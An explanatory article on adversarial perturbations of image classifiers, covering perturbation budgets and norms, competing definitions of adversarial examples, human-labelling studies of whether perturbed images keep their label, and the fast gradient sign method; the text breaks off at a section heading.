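# Adversarial perturbations of neural network inputs, and their use in attacking and explaining decisions

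## What are an adversarial perturbation and an attribution?

An adversarial perturbation is a small vector added to the input of a trained classifier to change its output. A change that a person hardly notices can make the classifier assign a photograph to an unrelated class. An attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to a particular output. Research on perturbations deals with errors and attacks, but it shares much of its mathematics with the use of attributions to explain outputs. Researchers compute both from the same derivatives, and altering an input to see whether the output changes is also a way to find out what the output depends on. Most of the experiments use images, but the definitions apply to any numerical input.

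### Scores, margins and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it is a vector x of 3,072 numbers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses the usual formal definition, in which the classifier is a function that maps such a vector to K scores, one for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

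Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph scores of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for ship, and so labels it cat. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, which is 1.5 here. The label changes if this margin falls below zero. Most networks convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. In this example, cat gets about 80%, dog 18% and ship 2%.

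The loss measures how badly these scores fit the ground-truth label, which is the correct class. In practice, this is usually the class that people assign to the image. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is 0.23; if it shows a dog, the loss is 1.73. Training adjusts the network's parameters, usually written θ, to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it.

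Both procedures rely on derivatives. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of a score, or of the loss, with respect to each input feature. If the derivative of the cat score with respect to one pixel value is 3, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the derivatives used in training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

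Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, displayed the input gradient as an image called a saliency map. They started from a linear model with class score wᵀx + b, in which the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it, with the input gradient at x₀ as its weights. For each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels. They also interpreted large derivatives as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most, which could serve as a recipe for an attack.

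The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs, and most experiments use a subset with a thousand classes.

### How large a perturbation may be

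The standard definition appears in Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. A perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget and p names the norm that measures size. The changed input x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than y, the ground-truth label of x. (Competing definitions differ over whether y is still the correct label after the change.)

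The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. Suppose an input has four features and δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, 0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, is the number of nonzero entries, 2. A small limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore allows a faint change to every pixel, while a small limit on the ℓ0 norm allows drastic changes to a few pixels.

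Researchers often write budgets as fractions of 255 because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which they divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each red, green and blue value move up or down by at most 8 on the original scale. This is the usual budget for small colour images. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses it for every dataset except one of greyscale tissue images, where it lowers the budget to 3/255 out of concern that a larger perturbation could change the true label.

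An ℓ∞ budget corresponds to very different ℓ2 lengths depending on the size of the image, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length is √3,072 × 0.031, or about 1.7, for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. By the same conversion, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) treats an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 on images of that larger size as roughly equal to an ℓ2 budget of 5. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead keeps a separate scale for each norm and labels both 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 "medium".

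People can often see a perturbation of 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked whether the photographs had been perturbed. People spotted the perturbation more than 80% of the time at 8/255, more than half the time at 4/255, and almost never at 1/255. They had seen sample perturbations beforehand, which probably helped them. Noticing a perturbation also doesn't mean that a person would misidentify the bird.

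Networks without special training fail under perturbations well below the visible range. In the same paper, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 92% accuracy on clean images to 39% at a budget of 1/255, 6% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. A network for the bird photographs fell from 74% to 0.15% at 1/255. This drop may be larger partly because those photographs have 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ℓ∞ budget allows seven times the ℓ2 length. Telling 200 bird species apart is also a finer task.

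### What an attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Every successful targeted attack therefore also meets the criterion for an untargeted one.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of an online service. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also lists grey-box attacks, in which the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Researchers study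 them because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

### The discovery of 2013

People had fooled simpler classifiers long before. NIST traces evasion attacks to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and two 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to attack several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks. That same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently found the effect in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

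They were testing an assumption that most people in the field took for granted. If a network classifies an image correctly, it should also classify correctly every image within some small distance of it, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what the picture shows. To look for violations, they took an image x and a wrong class l and posed a minimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

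Here f gives the label, and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition ensures the result is a valid image. The problem is to find the closest image to x that the network puts in class l.

An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues moved the first condition into the quantity to be minimised. They minimised c|δ| + loss(x + δ, l), which balances the size of the perturbation against the loss for the target class, and searched for a value of c at which the network labelled x + δ as l. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients. This procedure would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the perturbations it finds are only approximately the smallest.

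The method worked on every image they tried. One of their networks was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest and made deep networks the leading approach to image recognition. They perturbed a random selection of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and it then labelled every one "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root mean square change per pixel value, was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 255-step scale. They also perturbed images of cars so that a detector built on a network with about a billion parameters no longer recognised the cars.

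Szegedy and colleagues measured the effect more systematically on MNIST. For two networks with two hidden layers each, an average adversarial distortion of about 0.06 was enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%. Since an MNIST image has 784 pixels, that corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. The direction of δ matters far more than its length, since larger random perturbations did much less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network. When the standard deviation was 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

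They next fed the examples made for each network to the others. The table gives the resulting error rates in percent. Each row is the network they made the examples for, and each column is the network that received them. The three linear classifiers differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. "100-100" and "200-200" are the sizes of the hidden layers. The autoencoder classifier uses features that a network learned by reconstructing images.

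| Examples made for | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, weak decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
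| 200-200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise, weaker | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise, stronger | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Perturbations made for one network also cause errors in others, which is called transfer, but the error rate varies. Examples made for the 200-200 network caused a 20.3% error rate in the 100-100 network, where larger random noise caused no errors. The linear classifier with strong decay already misclassifies about a fifth of the undistorted images, so an error rate of 21% or 23% in its column is hardly evidence of transfer. The sets of examples that transfer best also have the largest distortions.

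To test whether perturbations also transfer between networks with no shared training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Minimal perturbations computed on a network from the first half caused only 5.9% errors in a network of the same design from the second half, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. The two networks were therefore sensitive to some of the same directions, although a perturbation just large enough to fool one is usually too small to fool the other.

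Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, but guessed that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near almost every test image. They also mixed such examples into the training data, an early form of adversarial training, and brought the test error of a 100-100 network below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone.

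### Attributions

An attribution explains a network's existing output, rather than changing it as an attack does, by assigning one number to each input feature. For images, *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual display as a heatmap with the same dimensions as the image. The saliency map is one simple kind. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image, because a feature can only matter in comparison with its absence. According to *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), the scores should be faithful, meaning that they identify what the classifier relies on, and should add up to the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's.

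A well-known example involves PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs. Roughly one fifth of its horse pictures have a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues computed attributions for an older type of classifier, not a deep network, that labelled such a picture "horse". The highest scores fell on the watermark, not the animal. When the researchers edited the watermark out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the car "horse". The attributions for a deep network on the same task lay mostly around the centre of the image and followed the objects themselves.

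The pasted watermark is also a perturbation, though an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would rule it out because it changes a few pixels a lot. It made a decision wrong, which is what an attacker wants, and it also confirmed what the decision depended on. A family of attribution methods uses perturbations for this second purpose. Nielsen and colleagues explain that these methods mask or alter one feature after another and record how the output changes.

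## What is the correct label after the perturbation?

The sports car with the pasted watermark was still a sports car, so "horse" was the wrong label. But some changes alter what a picture shows. In one MNIST image, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into what people read as a 5. The correct label is now 5, so a classifier that still labels the image 3 is wrong. Whether the changed image is an adversarial example depends on which label one compares the classifier's output with, and researchers have used three different labels.

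### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, set the definitions side by side. Write h for the trained classifier and c for the ground truth, an idealised function that returns the correct label of every input. An attacker turns an input x into a nearby input x′. The three definitions of a successful attack are:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)
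- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

Checking for a prediction change doesn't require knowing any correct label. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, and the classifier's task is to recover the label of x. The standard definition in the previous section is of this kind, since y is the label of x. The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, so h misclassifies any x′ inside it in the ordinary sense.

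The table applies each definition to an image that starts out as a 3.

| What happens to the 3 | c(x) | h(x) | c(x′) | h(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faint change, people still read 3, output becomes 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Redrawn so that people read 5, output stays 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | no | no | yes |
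| Redrawn so that people read 5, output becomes 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Redrawn so that people read 5, output becomes 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Misclassified from the start, output stays 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | no | yes | yes |
| Misclassified from the start, faint change corrects it | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | yes | no | no |

If the perturbation turns the 3 into a 5 and the classifier still outputs 3, the classifier is wrong only under the error-region definition. If it correctly outputs 5, the attack is successful under the other two definitions.

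Inputs that the classifier gets wrong from the start also make adversarial perturbations hard to define. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, accept that for such an input the zero vector is already an adversarial perturbation. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, ask whether a misclassified original is an adversarial version of a correctly classified neighbour. They leave the question open and keep the common definition, which applies only to originals that the classifier gets right. The textbook definition in Petersen and Zech (2025), *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, is narrower. It requires a correctly classified original, an unchanged true class and a wrong output for x′, so only the faint change in the table's first row qualifies.

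The three definitions are equivalent under two assumptions. If the classifier labels the original input correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same condition. If small changes never alter the correct label, then c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region are the same condition.

Different definitions of an adversarial example can give very different measurements of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied a toy problem in which the inputs are strings of random bits and each rule answers yes when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the correct rule needs four particular bits to be 1, while the learned rule needs those four and sixteen others. About half of the learned rule's twenty bits start at 0, so an attacker must flip ten bits on average to change its answer. The average is nearly the same, 9.5, under the corrupted-instance definition,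 which compares the learned rule's answer on the perturbed input with the correct answer for the original. But an attacker needs only two flips on average to make the learned rule wrong about the perturbed input, because once the four relevant bits are 1, the correct answer is yes and the learned rule almost always still answers no. The learned rule looks robust by the first two measurements because its answer is hard to change, but this also makes it wrong when the correct answer changes. FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, often produces rules that require too many bits.

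A perfect classifier, where h equals c everywhere, has no adversarial examples by the error-region definition, but it can have many by the other two, wherever an input lies close to a real boundary between classes. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition as the default.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that perturbed inputs normally come without labels, so the correct label c(x′) is unknown. They instead use the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the label of the original input.

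### Copying the original's label

Benchmarks also give x′ the label of x and count any other output as an error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the term "heuristic labeler" for this practice in adversarial training. They compared such training to a procedure in which the model selects new points for a person to label, except that the heuristic labeler replaces the person and copies labels from nearby points.

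In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on machine learning security, Goodfellow (2018) explains benchmarks in the same way. Having people label every attacked image would be slow and expensive, so researchers carry over labels from nearby images and choose the budget ε so that those labels stay correct. By this reasoning, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, because a larger ε lets the benchmark cover more of the input space. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that researchers keep perturbations small to make them imperceptible. He would prefer to test a classifier on every possible input, if they could all be labelled.

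Whether a perturbation can change the correct label also depends on the norm used to limit it. Goodfellow compared pairs of MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair from different classes in the ℓ2 norm was a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 looking like a 4, but its ℓ2 length is 4.8, so any ℓ2 budget that allows the noise also allows a change of class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the noise measures only 0.3, while the closest pair from different classes differs by 0.76. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 therefore looks safe for MNIST by this test, although the test compares only images in the dataset and an attacker may create others.

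Copying labels also leaves open what makes a label correct. Petersen and Zech interpret their ground-truth function as the way a human would classify the data. Goodfellow disagrees with that kind of definition. He defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model depart from correct behaviour, and he sees human labels as perhaps the best available approximation to what is correct. He doesn't treat them as the definition, because people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, and one could hope to build a system that is harder to fool than a person. The distinction hardly matters for digits, which people write for other people to read, but it does matter for a photograph of a bird, because the bird's species doesn't depend on what a viewer thinks. An edited file, however, doesn't correspond to an actual bird whose species could determine the correct label.

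### Redrawing digits within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether changes within the usual budgets keep the label. They assumed a labelling oracle, an idealised function that returns the true class of any input, or a special symbol ⊥ if the input shows no class at all, as with a meaningless scribble. An invariance-based adversarial example is then a changed input x′ that meets four conditions:

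- the classifier was right about the original x
- its output for x′ is the same as for x
- the oracle gives x′ a different class from x, and not ⊥
- x′ lies within the budget ε of x

This is the altered 3 that people read as a 5 but the classifier still labels 3. Without the last condition, any ordinary 8 that the classifier mistakes for a 3 would trivially count as a successful attack on every 3.

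To make such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues started from a test image and took images of other digits from the dataset. They shifted and rotated these slightly, which does not change the digit shown, and picked the one closest to the test image. For the ℓ0 attack, which limits the number of changed pixels, they then grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and changed only some of the clusters. This can turn an 8 into a 3 by removing parts of its left side, without copying every stroke of the other image. They made 100 images for each attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the budget.

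Forty people served as the oracle, each labelling 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label and that label differed from the original. This threshold is reasonable because people rarely disagree about clean digits. They agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unmodified images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

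| Attack | Budget | Images whose label changed for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated, ℓ0 | none fixed, successful images changed 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 does not guarantee that a digit keeps its correct label, and at 0.4 a person with a pixel editor can turn almost any digit into a different one. The automated attack misses some of these changes because it can only imitate digits already in the dataset.

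Tramèr and colleagues gave several classifiers the images that people now labelled differently. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new human label on 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained at that budget matched it on none. At 0.4, the ordinary network matched it on 51%, while the defence Binary-ABS (published robust accuracy at that budget: 60%) matched it on 8%. On the ℓ0 images, the ordinary network reached 80%. The counts are small, with about twenty clear label changes for the automated attack at 0.3, but every robust model matched the human labels less often than the ordinary network on every attack.

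The most telling case is a classifier proven to keep the original label on 87% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automated examples with the same limit, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 60% of the time (63% in the paper's detailed results). On the hand-made examples it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is valid, but it only guarantees that the output won't change, and many of these images should get a different label.

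The larger the budget used in adversarial training, the less often the model's labels matched people's. This harm also extends further beyond the training budget than the robustness does. A model trained at 0.3 has very little resistance to perturbations of 0.4, but a model trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on digits redrawn with perturbations of 0.3 or more.

A classifier can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still score well on normal test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and none of them look like the redrawn ones, so neither training nor testing penalises the model for getting those wrong. The dataset also contains shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it is a fairly good one, and it survives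 perturbations of 0.4. A model that relies on such a clue is accurate on the test set and very stable. Other clues are predictive but easy to disturb, and they may help to explain ordinary adversarial examples. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits weakens shortcuts such as pixel count. It brought the labels given by models trained at large budgets closer to people's, but these models still did worse than an ordinary network.

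### Why a better distance is hard to find

Replacing the ℓ∞ norm with a distance that tracks what people see might solve the problem. The distance would have to be what Tramèr and colleagues call aligned with the oracle, meaning that every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. If a distance lacks this property, there can be an image x with a class-changing image x₂ at distance ε\* and an image x₁ of the same class further away. No single budget then prevents both kinds of error, because a model that is stable only up to ε\* may misclassify x₁, while a model that is stable beyond ε\* wrongly gives x₂ the label of x.

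They then prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, someone could classify a new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. This would never make a mistake, because the nearest example always belongs to the right class by the definition of alignment. Conversely, a perfect classifier supplies an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise. Anyone who could specify exactly which perturbations keep the label would therefore already have solved the classification problem that the robust model was supposed to solve.

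The proof rules out a distance that is right for every input, but not one that is right more often than ℓ∞, and Muthukumar and colleagues have proposed a candidate. In their example, an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, though each alters some values by as much as 240/255. A fourth perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size turns it into a picture of something else, so any ℓ∞ budget that excludes this perturbation also excludes the other three.

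Their measure takes direction into account. A direction u is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true class. Let g(x, u) be the distance one can travel along u before that happens. The threat of a perturbation δ is then

threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ reaches in the direction u. If the class changes after 10 units along u, a perturbation that reaches 5 units in that direction has a threat of at least 0.5. Noise at right angles to every unsafe direction has a threat of 0, however long it is. The measure also has a sensible scale. When δ itself points in an unsafe direction, the maximum includes the length of δ divided by the distance to the boundary, so a threat below 1 means that δ stops short of it.

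Computing g exactly requires the ground truth, as the argument of Tramèr and colleagues suggests. Muthukumar and colleagues approximate g using the directions from x towards training images with other labels. In their ImageNet experiments, this approximation separated harmless corruptions from class-changing ones about as well as DreamSim, a neural network fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. However, an attacker can fool networks like DreamSim too.

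### Does the label survive in photographs?

A change of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel is about ten times the usual budget of 8/255 for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset with models that resisted large perturbations. Elsewhere they could only point to signs of the same problem, all from changes larger than 8/255. A change with an ℓ2 length of 19 can turn an ImageNet goldfinch into a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible. Other researchers had made a cat look like a shower curtain with an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, and had reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images with 25/255.

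The standard CIFAR-10 budget came under scrutiny in 2024, when Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset had stalled at about 71%. They first considered whether the models were just too small. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from several image generators, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

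loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants, with B and E depending on how realistic the artificial images are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. Even for perfectly realistic images, this remaining loss corresponded to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The formula showed that earlier models had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With a better balance of model size and data, and more computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, the best result at the time. But they estimated that reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that period's leading processors.

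They then looked at the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that had fooled their best model. Three team members labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. The human raters correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 about 44%. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, so people no longer gave the original label for about a tenth of the attacked images.

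This is close to the 90% that the formula predicts for an unlimited model, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as a sign that both numbers arise because some attacked images no longer show what their label says. Using a stricter test, they classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one confident human, gave the original label. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network did. Many of the others were unclear.

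The study is suggestive, not conclusive. The three human raters belonged to the research team, and they also misread some of the clean originals, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The formula extrapolates far beyond any model trained at the time. The two figures of 90% refer to different images, because an attack on a stronger model would produce different perturbed images. Still, 727 invalid images is a lot for a perturbation budget that most of the field had treated as safe.

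### Are people fooled, or has the picture changed?

When people label an image differently after an attack, the image may now show something else, or they may have made a mistake. How long they had to look at it helps distinguish between these cases.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that images they had perturbed to fool ordinary networks misled people who had limited time to classify them. Diochnos and colleagues remark that these images are confusing enough that "I do not know", the oracle's ⊥, is a plausible answer. An error that goes away when the viewer looks longer is best understood as an illusion, which fits Goodfellow's distinction between perception and truth.

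Perturbations computed on robust networks have a more lasting effect. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Gaziv and colleagues changed what people saw in high-resolution ImageNet photographs using small ℓ2 perturbations of a size that researchers often describe as unnoticeable. People were easier to mislead if the attacked network had first been made robust, and extra time did not always help them find the original category. The same was true of the CIFAR-10 images in Bartoldson and colleagues' own study. If careful viewers with unlimited time see a different object, it is hard to insist that the old label is still the correct one. (Veerabadran and colleagues also reported in 2023 that adversarial images can sway people.)

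The more robust a network is, the more an attack on it has to change what the picture shows, so the label that a benchmark copies from the original picture becomes less reliable.

The results also suggest that robust networks respond to images somewhat as people do, but the resemblance is only partial. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested it more stringently in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, and looked for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. They generated these images with BigGAN, a network that makes pictures from a list of random numbers and a choice of classes, rather than by perturbing photographs. They adjusted BigGAN's inputs until one classifier was confident that the picture showed, say, a lion and the other that it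 showed a race car. This produced 1,008 images from eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 168 images each, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

People mostly agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images made so that a given classifier would disagree with another, that classifier's output predicted a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Its predictions were no better for images on which all ten viewers agreed, or for choices that people were certain about.

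The average agreement over all four classifiers had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers and a person agrees with exactly one of them. An individual classifier could still have scored far from 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's category boundaries, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the experiment, none of the four stood out as closer to people than the others.

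Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images, which gives a fairer estimate of the general gap between models and people. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust accuracy did not predict which models agreed most often with people.

These results are consistent with the models doing what they were trained to do. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its output stable in a small neighbourhood around each photograph. It does not directly constrain the output outside those neighbourhoods, where most of the generated pictures probably lie. A network can correctly classify every image within 4/255 of a lion photograph and still have a boundary between lions and race cars where no person would put it.

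### What a robustness score measures

Benchmarks compute robust accuracy as the share of test images for which the attack found no perturbation within the budget that made the model's output differ from the original label. Muthukumar and colleagues describe it as a measure of stability, not correctness. Stability and correctness are the same only if no perturbation within the budget changes the image's correct label.

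The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.71% on attacked images, judged by the original labels. But their raters could not reliably match 7.27% of the test images to those labels. Leaving these images out raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 percentage points. The correction therefore brings the model closer to a perfect score but not to human performance, which is arguably the better target.

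This correction has to be redone for each model. The 727 images became invalid under an attack on one model, and an attack on another will invalidate different images. To compare models fairly, researchers would have to show people the attacked images for each model, which is the work that copying labels was meant to avoid.

A model's score can also be too high. If a tenth of the attacked images really show something other than their label, a model can score 100% only by giving the old label to pictures in which people see another object. Whether a higher score is better therefore depends on the size of the perturbation. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, people can hardly see the change, so an output that stays the same is almost certainly correct. At 0.4 on MNIST, a higher score can mean a worse classifier. At the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, most errors are still real errors, but the closer a model's score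 gets to 90%, the less anyone can learn from its remaining errors until people have looked at the images.

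## How is a perturbation computed when the model is known?

In a white-box attack, the search for a perturbation is an optimisation problem, and there are two common ways to pose it. One is to fix the budget and look for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and y is the label of x. The other is to fix the outcome and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

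minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where f gives the label. In both problems x + δ must also be a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues approximately solved a targeted version of the second problem in 2013. The first is enough to measure robust accuracy at one budget. An exact solution to the second would give each image's distance to the nearest change of label, and therefore the robust accuracy at every budget.

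### One step along the gradient

A network's loss is too complicated to maximise exactly, but close to x a linear function approximates it:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g is the input gradient of the loss. The attacker now only has to make g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each entry of δ separately. The best choice is +ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative, so δ = ε sign(g), and the approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits g·δ to ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and δ reaches this limit only if it points in the same direction as g. The best step is then δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₂.

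Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the ℓ∞ step in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate to 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%. This ε isn't comparable with 8/255, because the researchers had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. They took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

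### An example by hand

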